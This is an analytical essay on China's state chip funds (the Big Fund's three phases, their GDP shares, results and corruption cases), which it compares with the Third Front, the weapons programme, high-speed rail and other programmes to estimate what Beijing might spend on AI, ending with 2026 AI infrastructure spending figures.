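One factory in Beijing shows how the fund buys and sells. SMIC controlled the company that ran it with 51% of the equity, and the Big Fund (32%) and Beijing investment companies (17%) supplied the rest. *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that SMIC bought out the other investors in June 2026 with new SMIC shares worth 40.6 billion yuan. The Big Fund received shares worth 26.5 billion yuan for a stake with a book value of about 13.4 billion. It has to keep the shares for a year, but can then sell them on the stock market much more easily than it could have sold its stake in the factory.

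The fund also attracts other investors, because they can expect the state to support a firm it partly owns. Phase I drew more than 500 billion yuan from local and private funds and Phase II nearly 600 billion, according to 环球网's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点*, a Chinese news report. That is about 3.6 yuan of outside money for each yuan from Phase I and 2.9 for each yuan from Phase II. But some of these investors would have bought chip firms anyway, and some of the money may be counted more than once.

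The Beijing factory shows how that can happen. One of its smaller owners was a Beijing chip fund with 3.9 billion yuan, of which the Big Fund had promised 18%. E-Town, a Beijing development company, owns a tenth of the Big Fund's Phase I. It also invested in the Beijing chip fund through a subsidiary and held nearly 6% of the factory directly. A yuan that E-Town put into the Big Fund could pass through the Beijing fund to the factory, so adding up the capital of all three could count it three times.

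### The three phases as shares of GDP

Phase I raised 138.7 billion yuan and finished investing in May 2018. Phase II followed in 2019 with 204.2 billion, and Phase III in May 2024 with 344 billion. The fund has not published yearly spending for any phase, so the table spreads each total evenly over an assumed period. For Phase III, the table divides by China's 2025 GDP, which makes the shares slightly too high for later years.

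| Phase | Total (billion yuan) | Assumed spending period | Spending per year (billion yuan) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 138.7 | 2015–18 | 35 | 0.04% |
| II | 204.2 | 2019–23 | 41 | 0.04% |
| III, fast | 344 | 5 years | 69 | 0.05% |
| III, at the pace the banks pay in | 344 | 10 years | 34 | 0.025% |
| III, over its reported life | 344 | 15 years | 23 | 0.016% |

Phase II is still investing, so its spending overlaps with Phase III's. If Phase II kept spending 41 billion yuan a year while Phase III spent at the fast rate, their combined spending would reach 0.08% of GDP. The peak-year share is therefore probably below 0.1%, compared with 2.1% for railways in 2010 and about 7% for the Third Front.

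Some published figures would make these shares ten times larger. The timeline in *Semiconductors*, an overview by the German China-research institute MERICS, gives 2 trillion yuan for Phase II and 3.4 trillion for Phase III. The euro amounts beside them, €25.6 billion and €44.3 billion, correspond to 204 billion and 344 billion yuan, and the overview's introduction gives the correct total of 686 billion. The *Announcement on External Investment* from ICBC, China's largest bank, confirms the smaller figure for Phase III. It gives the fund's registered capital as 344 billion yuan and the bank's own contribution as 21.5 billion, or 6.25% of the total. The mistake probably comes from converting the Chinese unit *yi*, as with the cost of the Third Front.

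Phase I has a smaller discrepancy. It raised 138.7 billion yuan, but its registered capital was 98.7 billion, so the remaining 40 billion must have come in another form, perhaps as preference shares.

Gross spending also overstates what the chip funds have cost the state. Phase I had raised 138.7 billion yuan, and at the end of 2024 it reported net assets of 198 billion yuan and a profit of 26.6 billion for the year. These accounts are unaudited, and the value of the assets depends heavily on the prices of Chinese chip shares, but the fund seems to have made money for its owners. A state that bought AI chips directly could not expect the same, because the chips would soon lose their value.

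### The wider cost of supporting chips

The Big Fund is only one of the ways China pays for its chip industry. In comments to the US government, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, lists cheap loans from state banks, grants, tax breaks, lower utility rates and free or discounted land. The association has an interest in making this support look large, but Boullenois, Kratz and Rosen (2025) describe much the same methods across Chinese industry in *Far From Normal*. They also warn that local governments hand out much of the money and that China is unwilling to share the details.

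Like the Big Fund, local governments often buy stakes in chip companies. The city of Hefei took a majority stake in the joint venture that created the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2017, according to *Why China Succeeds* (2026). In September 2026 the city of Wuxi set up a company with 6 billion yuan to buy a fifth of a new plant for Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026). The city had already put 5.8 billion yuan into the previous plant. Guangdong province has a chip fund of 11 billion yuan, and Shenzhen has one of 5 billion. State insurers and chip firms are also starting small funds, including one of 3.9 billion yuan described in Cao's *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (2026).

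The best figure for grants, tax relief and cheap finance comes from the OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets*, which found that 21 large chip firms around the world received more than $50 billion in government support between 2014 and 2018. Cheap loans and equity were heavily concentrated in one jurisdiction, which TechNode (2019), reporting on the same study, identifies as China. But Samsung, Intel and others also received large sums. If Chinese firms had received all $50 billion, it would have been 0.09% of China's GDP over those years.

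Subsidies can also be measured by how much they reduce the cost of a factory. Ito (2022) cites an estimate that building an advanced chip plant and running it for ten years costs 63% as much in China as in the United States, and that subsidies explain 70% of the difference. If the American plant cost $10 billion over that period, the Chinese one would cost its owner $6.3 billion, and the state would in effect pay another $2.6 billion, or 29% of the combined $8.9 billion. On this estimate, the chip firms and their investors still pay most of the cost.

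Firms also reinvest what they earn. From 2023 to 2025, SMIC's operations brought in 66 billion yuan in cash, and it spent a net 115 billion on investments. Most of the difference came from lenders and shareholders. No comparable total exists for the whole industry, so the table uses an assumed figure of five times SMIC's reinvestment for all Chinese chip firms together.

| Source of money | Amount (billion yuan) | Period | Average share of GDP |
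|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, Phases I and II | 343 | 2014–23 | 0.04% |
| Local and private money that they drew in | about 1,100 | 2014–23 | 0.12% |
| Grants, tax relief and cheap finance | at most 335 for the firms in the OECD study | 2014–18 | up to 0.09% |
| Firms' own cash, at five times SMIC's | about 330 | 2023–25 | 0.08% |
| All four | – | – | about 0.3% |

The total is rough. It mixes different years, the five-times multiple is a guess, and the OECD's figure leaves out smaller firms. The total also counts some money twice, because cheap equity from the Big Fund is part of both the first and third rows. Even if the total were doubled, it would only match the 0.64% of GDP that China spent on railways in 2025. Much of it is also commercial money that firms would have invested without a national programme, so the programme added less spending than the total suggests.

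China has used the same financial method on a far larger scale across all industries. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2022), state-owned venture funds raised about 6.2 trillion yuan, almost all of it in the eight years to 2021. That equals about 0.9% of GDP a year, more than twenty times the Big Fund's share. So the method did not keep the chip funds small, and Beijing could have directed more of this money to chips, although some funds don't spend all they raise.

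### What the money achieved

China's original goal, set in 2015, was to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to Tiffert's history of Chinese chip policy. It fell far short of both targets. KrASIA's *‘Made in China’ chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency*, published some years before the 2025 deadline, put the share at 16%. Chinascope, relying on a Japanese newspaper report, puts the 2024 share at about 33%. The two estimates may not count foreign-owned factories in China in the same way, but they suggest real progress from a low base. Executives of 13 leading Chinese firms have set a target of 80% by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). To meet that target, the share would have to rise nearly eight percentage points a year from its 2024 level.

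A national average hides large differences between kinds of chip. China does well in assembly and packaging, and in chips made with older methods. Its share of world capacity for silicon wafers, the discs on which factories print chips, rose from a negligible level at the start of the decade to more than 25% in 2025, according to Semafor's *China increases silicon wafer targets in global chip race* (2026). Beijing wants Chinese chipmakers to buy more than 70% of their wafers at home in 2026. KrASIA, in *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* (2026), describes this as an unspoken order and expects chipmakers to comply, although earlier self-sufficiency goals fell short. Guaranteed customers have probably helped the wafer makers as much as state capital has.

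Memory chips are the clearest success among the fund's large investments. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and is largely responsible for raising China's share of the world market from 0.6% to 5% in four years, according to MERICS. It is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker by capacity, but it still mostly makes older types and is working towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. YMTC, in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. The first two phases of the Big Fund together own 23% of YMTC, and Phase II owns about 9% of CXMT, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

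Advanced processors have been much harder to make. SMIC makes phone and AI chips for Huawei with a 7-nanometre process (the number labels a generation of technology, and smaller is newer). Taiwan's TSMC, the world leader, introduced its own 7-nanometre process in 2018, so MERICS estimates that SMIC lags by roughly five years. SMIC also makes few of these chips compared with what China needs. A Goldman Sachs forecast reported by the Financial News (2026) put Chinese factories' supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below 92% short of the country's demand in 2025. The forecast's growth rates imply a supply of about 9,000 wafers a month, against demand for nearly 130,000.

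Goldman Sachs expects supply to grow by 46% a year to 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, 34% short of the 619,000 needed to meet demand. Growth that fast for ten years would be remarkable, but the measure would still count 7-nanometre wafers as advanced 17 years after TSMC first made them.

Chipmaking equipment is the main obstacle. Chinese firms such as AMEC and NAURA sell machines for etching and coating wafers, and the government expects new factories to buy more than half of their equipment at home. But China still can't make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines to print each layer in several passes, and in 2025 it began testing a Chinese-made machine of this older type. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China’s chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025)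 concludes that equipment and materials make full self-sufficiency unlikely soon.

### Failed projects and corruption

Wuhan Hongxin, the most notorious failure, was outside the Big Fund. Founded in 2017, it planned to spend 128 billion yuan, nearly as much as all of Phase I, on factories for 14- and 7-nanometre chips. Its private founders had no record in chipmaking, but a district government in Wuhan backed them and they recruited a former senior TSMC executive. The money ran out in 2020 with the factory unfinished, and local officials took the company over.

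Wuhan Hongxin shows a weakness of local competition. Officials' careers depend on the local economy, so they want a chip industry in their own city whether or not the city has an advantage in chips. An analysis by the IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, finds that local governments subsidise every part of the industry, which creates waste as well as intense competition. YMTC and CXMT came out of the same system, so stricter central control might also have prevented some of the successes.

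Tsinghua Unigroup, majority-owned by Tsinghua University, failed because it had borrowed heavily to buy chip firms. It defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-supervised restructuring. Its lenders and shareholders lost money, but the group had built a serious memory maker, YMTC, which survived. Wuhan, by contrast, got almost nothing usable from Hongxin.

Several Big Fund executives came under investigation for corruption from July 2022, including the fund's former general manager, Ding Wenwu, and a former president, Lu Jun. Both were still awaiting trial in 2026, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026). Lee writes in *China’s Big Fund 3.0* that Phase II also made poor investment choices. Stakes in unlisted companies have no market price, so the people who buy them have a lot of discretion. The amount the fund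 lost to corruption is unknown. Phase I's profits suggest that corruption did not ruin it financially, but they don't show whether the best firms got the money.

### The 2026 turn: selling old stakes, buying into new segments

Phase I is now selling its investments. In 2024 it took in 16.4 billion yuan more from them than it paid out, and in December 2025 its shareholders cut its registered capital by 18 billion yuan. In early 2026 the Big Fund announced or completed a series of share sales. It planned to sell up to 2% of Anlogic, a loss-making chip designer in which it held 5.7%, and up to 3% of a Shanghai wafer maker in which it held 15.5%. Caixin Global's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) describes the sales as a normal step in the life cycle of the fund's early phases.

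Beijing seems to be moving its support to other parts of the industry rather than ending it. Most of the fund's sales are for a few percent of a company or less, it took shares rather than cash for its stake in the Beijing factory, and Phase III is larger than the first two phases combined. These facts don't support China Policy's summary, which describes the sales as the end of a decade of subsidies, after which firms must survive alone.

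About 70% of what the fund had invested by 2021 went into chip fabrication plants, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry*. Phase III avoids factories for older chips and, according to TrendForce, invests in advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI computing chips. Packaging matters more than it used to because a firm that can't make the smallest circuits can still build faster processors by joining several chips closely together. In one of its main deals, Phase III put 450 million yuan into a firm that makes machines for stacking high-bandwidth memory. In others, it bought stakes in designers of AI processors and of the switching chips that connect them.

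The two deals whose size TrendForce reports total 750 million yuan, or 0.2% of Phase III's 344 billion, more than two years after the fund's launch. Other deals may be much larger, and shareholders have ten years to pay in their capital. But equipment and packaging firms are smaller than chip factories and can't use tens of billions of yuan at once. If the fund has trouble finding enough good firms to buy, the industry can't absorb much more money in the segments where China most needs progress.

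### Does the record show that money cannot buy the frontier?

Some people take the missed targets as evidence that China tried to buy its way to the front of the chip industry and failed. The timing gives this reading some support, because the United States did not impose its broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment until October 2022, eight years after Phase I began. China's chipmakers could buy most foreign equipment for much of that time and still fell far short of the 2020 target. *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024) reports that China's leaders were frustrated by years of failure to replace American chips. Chipmaking also depends on experience built up over many product generations, and the leading firms keep advancing while others learn.

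The opposite reading is that the funds were too small, and the export controls too tight, to show what large spending can achieve. Phase I spent about 0.04% of GDP a year and spread it over 75 projects in 23 companies, so no single firm received enough to catch up with TSMC quickly. Phase III, at about $51 billion, is not much bigger than the $39 billion of grants in the American CHIPS Act of 2022, and the United States already led in chip design. China also could not buy an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML at any price once the Dutch government refused to let the company sell them to China.

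Differences between segments partly support the second reading, that export controls were the main obstacle. China has gained a lot of ground in wafers and memory, which would be unlikely if state money were useless. Its progress has been slowest in advanced processors and lithography, where the controls are strictest. However, the United States aimed its controls at the most difficult technologies, which China would have found hard to master anyway. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* found that Chinese firms advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or had no established world leader. Advanced processors need a lot of capital and have a large home market, but the industry already has an established world leader.

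Export controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. Huawei turned to SMIC because it could no longer buy from TSMC, and its orders gave SMIC a reason to develop a 7-nanometre process that buyers with a choice might not have wanted. Without the controls, China would have had better chipmaking machines but less demand for its own chips. It is hard to know which effect was larger, and the answer may differ between memory and processors.

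The chip funds can't show what China would get for 1% of GDP, because it has never spent close to that on chips. They are better evidence of how much Beijing chose to spend on a technology it considered vital. Phase I was worth 0.22% of GDP in its launch year, Phase II 0.21% and Phase III 0.26%. American pressure on China's technology firms grew enormously over those ten years, but the size of the fund relative to GDP rose by less than a fifth. Without the 114 billion yuan from the banks, Phase III would have been only 0.17%, the smallest of the three. Foreign pressure led Mao's government to spend several percent of GDP within two years, but it has not led to comparable spending through the chip funds.

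## Comparing the four programmes and deciding how much weight each deserves

China spent roughly a hundred times as large a share of its GDP on the Third Front as it has spent on the chip funds, so any estimate of what it might spend on AI depends heavily on which programme the forecaster treats as the closest match.

| Programme | Years | Peak-year share | Average share | Source of money | Main scarce input | Result | Confidence in the figures |
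|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Front | 1964–80 | about 7% | 4.8% | State budget | Engineers, skilled workers, machinery | Useful railways, many idle or unfinished plants | Fair for the average, low for the peak |
| Two Bombs, One Satellite | 1955–70 | 1.1% (nuclear part only) | 1–2% (nuclear part about 0.9%) | State budget | Scientists | Met its main goals | Low |
| High-speed rail | 2004– | 1–1.5% (all railways 2.1%) | 0.4–0.65% | Bank loans, bonds, provincial land | Credit | 50,000 km of line; the main routes were worth building, many short ones were not | High for all railways, fair for high-speed lines |
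| Chip funds | 2014– | below 0.1% | 0.04–0.06% | Finance ministry, state banks and state firms | Foreign chipmaking machines | Gains in memory and wafers, far behind in advanced processors | High for the totals, low for single years |

The Third Front's average would be only 0.5% if the total in Meyskens's book were right. Factory counts, which don't depend on either cost figure, suggest that this total is too low. Fan and Zou found that the Third Front region had 13% of the large and medium-sized plants founded before 1964 and 32% of those founded between 1964 and 1978. Meyskens's total implies that the programme received 4% of the national construction budget, which could hardly have paid for such a shift.

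The weapons figures are the weakest. Barnett quotes an estimate by the American strategist Morton Halperin that the nuclear programme cost "approximately 2%" of GNP. Halperin did not make clear whether this meant 2% of one year's output or of every year's. The first reading gives a total of $700 million to $900 million, and the second $6.8 billion.

### Threat, technique and results

The two programmes with the highest average shares both began when China's leaders feared attack and drew on a planned economy. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of fear from the effect of planning. The chip funds stayed small despite a decade of American pressure, which is weak evidence that planning mattered more, but losing access to foreign chips is much less frightening than an invasion. The Third Front and the weapons programme also had the same leaders, were funded from the same budget and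 may have shared some factories, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated cases would.

Spending also rose highest where engineers already knew what to build, such as steelworks, power stations and railways, and planners could open dozens of sites at once. China's bomb designers had to solve one problem before starting the next, and its chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines at any price. This pattern is clearer in the peak shares than in the averages, since the weapons programme took a larger average share than high-speed rail.

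A programme's share of GDP is a poor guide to its success. The Third Front took the largest share and has the worst record. Naughton notes that Chinese writers celebrate the workers' sacrifices but never discuss whether the programme was worth its cost, so Chinese accounts probably make it look better than it was.

The weapons programme achieved much more with much less money. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes this partly to the programme's protection from Mao's campaigns. It contrasts the programme with submarine-launched missiles, which came under the navy. The navy could not shield its staff as the army did, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted that work much more. Submarine-launched missiles are also difficult to build, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of protection.

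The breadth of the goal mattered too, since the government built the bomb but missed a broader goal that relied on the same few scientists. In 1956, a year after deciding to build the bomb, it adopted a twelve-year plan to bring Chinese science and technology close to Western levels by the late 1960s. By the mid-1960s the CIA thought that goal had been delayed indefinitely, partly because the weapons programme had taken the best people.

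### Scoring each case for likeness to an AI effort

Forecasters who disagree tend to each insist on a different set of past cases. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting methods, calls this "reference class tennis". It recommends using several sets, weighting them by relevance and then adjusting for what is known about the new case.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a similar, formal method by asking experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With the structured method, experts listed similar past cases, rated how close each was and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, and 60% when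 the expert could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Predicting a decision is different from predicting a sum of money, so the result supports the general approach more than any particular set of weights.

For the four Chinese programmes, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Choose the criteria before looking at the shares of GDP.
2. Give each programme 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion, where 0 means unlike a national AI effort and 2 means very like one.
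3. Add up each programme's points and divide by the points of all the programmes together. The result is its weight.
4. Have a second person score the programmes separately. In Green and Armstrong's experiments, collaboration did not improve the forecasts.

Five criteria seem the most important, because each could change how much a state spends:

- **Perceived threat.** Leaders who fear for the country's survival will accept a higher cost.
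- **Economic system.** Planners can redirect investment by order, while a government that relies on banks and firms has to persuade or pressure them.
- **Dependence on foreign technology.** A programme that needs foreign equipment can stall however much money it has. Beijing is drafting a plan for a national network of AI data centres in which at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, and Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warns that the country may not make enough chips for it.
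- **Lifetime of what is built.** Short-lived equipment needs continual replacement.
- **Private firms already active.** State money may replace private spending instead of adding to it, and the firms may also be better at the work. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, recalls that in 1984 a group of entrepreneurs founded China's first private computer company, which quickly overtook the state's own efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters.

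Observers disagree about the first criterion in particular. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the advantage in AI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, is now one of the state's main aims. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate *An anon asks the question* argues that Beijing's early enthusiasm was for facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation, which is very different from a race to AGI.

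Suppose one scorer agrees with Jamestown and treats AI as a matter of national security, while another agrees with the sceptic and treats it as industrial policy. Each cell below gives the security scorer's points first and the industry scorer's second.

| Criterion | Third Front | Two Bombs, One Satellite | High-speed rail | Chip funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
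| Economic system | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Dependence on foreign technology | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Lifetime of what is built | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Private firms already active | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Total | 2 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 7 / 9 |
| Weight | 12.5% / 0% | 31% / 7% | 12.5% / 29% | 44% / 64% |

Both scorers can defend their scores. The security scorer gives the weapons programme a point for its economic system because a central commission could again give orders to state companies. State telecoms firms would run most of the planned data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). The industry scorer argues that the rest of the economy has changed too much for the comparison to hold.

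On foreign technology, the security scorer sees a close match between the Soviet withdrawal of 1960 and today's export controls. The industry scorer gives the bomb programme only one point, because China could build bombs without a steady supply of foreign machines once it had learned how. The industry scorer also gives the railways a point because they began with foreign designs, but the security scorer gives them none because the foreign firms were willing to sell. The chip funds get a point for equipment lifetime because chipmaking equipment ages faster than railway track, though more slowly than AI chips.

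The two agree that the chip funds are the closest match. They disagree most about the weapons programme, but their disagreement about the Third Front has a larger effect on a weighted average. The Third Front's share was 4.8% of GDP, so giving it a weight of 12.5% adds 0.6% of GDP to the average. The chip funds would add at most 0.06% of GDP, even with all the weight. A forecaster who averages the shares should therefore give the result both with and without the Third Front.

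Counting all five criteria equally is also a judgement. If the security scorer counted threat twice, the Third Front's weight would rise from 12.5% to 19% and the chip funds' would fall from 44% to 38%.

### The cases left out

Weighting the programmes cannot correct for a bad choice of cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class worked better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. The four programmes are closer to a few familiar analogies than to a reference class. They are famous because they were very large or because the state is proud of them, and neither makes a programme typical.

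| Omitted programme | Years | Share of GDP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | 1958–60 | 27% in 1960, for all capital construction | Famine that killed around 30 million people |
| Three Gorges Dam | 1994–2009 | about 0.08% on average | 22.5 gigawatts of capacity; 1.4 million people had to move |
| Stimulus of November 2008 | 2009–10 | about 5.5% a year, as announced | Railway investment doubled between 2008 and 2010 |

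Including the **Great Leap Forward** would raise the top of the range well above the Third Front. The Leap's 27% of GDP covers all capital construction, so the campaign's central steel drive took less, but the figure also leaves out most of the labour of the villagers who ran small furnaces. In 1964, after the economy had recovered, capital construction took 9.9% of GDP, so the Leap pushed investment roughly 17 percentage points above a normal level. Leaving the Leap out would make very high spending look safer than it was.

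**The Three Gorges Dam** has the opposite effect. It cost 184.9 billion yuan, within its budget, according to an official quoted in Xinhua's *Three Gorges Project spending within budget* (2009). CGTN's *Three Gorges Project gets 'completion acceptance'* (2020) gives a cost of more than 200 billion yuan between December 1994 and December 2009. China's GDP over those years totalled roughly 240 trillion yuan, so the dam took up about 0.08% of GDP on average.

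Critics dispute the official cost. An opinion piece in HuffPost puts it at $60 billion, compared with the $9 billion the legislature approved in 1992. Even $60 billion would be only about 0.17% of GDP, so the world's largest hydropower project put little strain on the national economy. But many of the people it displaced suffered terribly. The project flooded 13 cities, 140 towns and 1,350 villages, according to the New Statesman.

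The dam also became less important to the country while it was being built. In 1993, its planned output seemed enough to meet 10% of China's energy needs, but demand grew so fast that the figure fell to perhaps 3%, according to National Geographic's *China's Three Gorges Dam, by the Numbers*.

**The 2008 stimulus** shows how quickly Beijing can raise spending in an economy that relies on bank credit. The announced 4 trillion yuan, spread over 2009 and 2010, comes to 5.5% of GDP a year. But this was promised money, and some of it would have been spent anyway. It also went to many kinds of projects, including the railways already in the comparison. The stimulus is therefore much better evidence of the state's power to stimulate the whole economy than of what it would spend on one technology.

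**Solar power and electric cars** are better evidence on the success rate than on the range of shares. Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026), in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, report that China's most dramatic gains in world market share in the 2020s were in electric vehicles and clean energy. The state's part of the cost is hard to isolate, because support came through tax relief, cheap loans and payments to buyers as well as direct grants. But both industries had many competing private firms, as Chinese AI does. The two cases are strong evidence against concluding from the chip funds alone that state money achieves little in advanced industries.

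The hardest programmes to find are those that leaders announced with fanfare and then barely funded. China has already had one such "megaproject" in AI. ChinaTalk's sceptic says the state spent only about $300 million on it, spread over dozens of small research projects. Even if spent in a single year, that would have been about 0.002% of GDP. The programme began with the same sort of promise as the others, but histories of Chinese megaprojects leave it out because it stayed small.

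A fairer rule would include every programme that the top leadership declared a national priority, whatever it went on to spend. Applying this rule properly would require searching decades of plans and speeches, but the programmes discussed here allow a rough version. Five of them aimed at a single technology or structure and have a usable cost figure: the AI megaproject, the chip funds, the dam, high-speed rail and the weapons programme. The middle one by average share is the dam, at 0.08%. The midpoint of the original four is about 1%, more than ten times as high.

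Part of that drop comes from removing the Third Front, which was never a single-technology programme. A longer list could lower the middle share further, because small programmes are far more common than large ones. The middle share is therefore useful as evidence that most national priorities never receive 1% of GDP, but not as a forecast of what Beijing would spend once it had decided on a huge effort.

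### What China chose and what it could have done

All these figures show what leaders chose to spend, which may be much less than they could have spent. China spent less than 0.1% of GDP a year through its chip funds, but nobody believes that was all it could afford.

Because a government cannot spend more than it is able to, a programme's peak-year share is a lower bound on what was possible at the time. The Third Front, which is mainly evidence of what Beijing was able to spend, puts this bound at about 7% for Mao's planned economy. For the later economy, in which banks supply much of the money, the 2.1% that went to all railways in 2010 is the highest share in the comparison that the state is known to have spent on one sector. The chip funds' bound is too low to be useful, and the funds are instead evidence of what Beijing was willing to spend.

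How far the true limit lay above the peak depends on why spending stopped rising:

- In 1960 the Great Leap ran into famine. Investment had already gone beyond anything the country could sustain, so "possible" here includes the ruinous.
- The Third Front lost urgency when relations with the United States improved. China might have been able to spend more for a few years, although its builders were already finishing a smaller part of what they started.
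- Railway investment fell in 2011 because lenders lost confidence, but the state soon restored the ministry's credit. This suggests that the ministry had reached its limit and the country had not.
- The weapons programme ran short of people before it ran short of money. The CIA thought that between 300 and 1,000 scientists and engineers worked on its nuclear part. Doubling the budget would not have doubled their number.

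A lower bound based on past spending may also no longer hold. Railway spending peaked in 2010, when the economy was growing quickly. Boullenois and colleagues describe slower growth, rising pressure on public finances and falling returns on investment. They also find that Beijing is tightening its control over bank lending, capital markets and state investment funds, which would make it easier to direct money to a single priority. China may now have less to spend than in 2010 but more control over where the money goes. This makes 2.1% a plausible guide to its present capacity, though not a guaranteed minimum.

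The distinction also affects how to use the American precedents. Berg and Ho assume ample political support for their American project and say they are not predicting it, so their $244 billion a year is an estimate of what a determined government could spend. The equivalent estimate for China comes from the highest share reached under conditions like today's and doesn't use the weights. The weights are for estimating what Beijing would probably choose to spend, and for that purpose the chip funds and the forgotten AI megaproject count for more than the Third Front.

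## What China spends on AI now, and who pays

Chinese firms plan to spend about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice what they spent in 2025. That is 0.66% of China's 2025 GDP, about the same share as all railway investment. Companies pay for most of it. A national AI effort would therefore start from a high and fast-rising base.

### The 2026 baseline

The figure of 932 billion yuan for 2026 comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study that draws on the spending plans of large Chinese firms. It would be a 103% rise from 2025, which implies that 2025 spending was about 459 billion yuan, or 0.33% of GDP. Rhodium expects more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027, and its 39% growth rate and $193 billion figure both imply nearly 1.3 trillion. That would be about 0.85% of GDP if GDP in current prices grows by 4% a year. AI spending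 would then have risen by half a percent of GDP in two years, compared with the roughly 0.7% added by the railway boom of 2009–10.

Rhodium puts US data-centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026, so China spends about 17% as much. The gap is smaller relative to GDP. American firms are spending about 2.6% of US GDP, based on Berg and Ho's mid-2025 GDP figure of $30.5 trillion, which is four times China's share. To match the American share, China would have to spend nearly 3.7 trillion yuan a year.

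China looks stronger when analysts measure data centres by power capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, or 43% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. But China's capacity was built up over many years, much of it before the AI boom, and power capacity is a poor guide to how many AI chips the buildings hold.

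The rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026, almost the same as Rhodium's forecast and up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. For 2027 Moody's expects $165 billion, which is $28 billion below Rhodium's forecast, so the baseline for that year is much less certain. Both forecasts for 2026 probably rely on the same company announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

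### Which firms the total includes

Rhodium's total almost certainly includes ByteDance, the private company that created TikTok and the largest spender, although ByteDance is not on Rhodium's list of surveyed firms. Rhodium writes that ByteDance's enlarged spending plan contributes more to this year's growth than any other firm's. The list has 13 companies: the internet firms Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the equipment maker Huawei, the state telecom firms China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and four data-centre operators. Rhodium calls all of them listed companies, although Huawei has never sold shares on a stock market.

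The arithmetic supports this. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If they keep up the second quarter's pace, which Everlyn and colleagues put at $20 billion, their total for the year will be about 475 billion yuan. If the overall total excluded ByteDance, the other 457 billion would have to come from the telecom firms, Huawei and six much smaller companies, which is hard to believe. An older forecast also fits. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites Renmin University researchers who expected China's technology giants, including ByteDance and the three telecom firms, to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, close to the 459 billion implied by Rhodium's growth rate.

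ByteDance plans up to $70 billion (469 billion yuan) of capital spending. Adding the full amount to the 475 billion yuan would exceed Rhodium's total, even before counting the telecom firms. Rhodium has probably counted only part of ByteDance's plan, perhaps because some of the money will go abroad or to things other than AI.

Capital spending also misses some of what firms pay for computing. Tencent's capital spending was 59 billion yuan in the second quarter, but it also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it recorded under operating cash flow. Chinese firms also rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud companies, and this rent is a running cost rather than capital spending. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre space, so its landlords pay for the buildings, and several of the largest landlords are unlisted companies outside Rhodium's survey.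 However, the total may overcount by including data centres that Chinese firms are equipping overseas. These errors partly cancel, and 0.6% to 0.8% of GDP is a fair range for what Chinese firms spend on AI compute in 2026.

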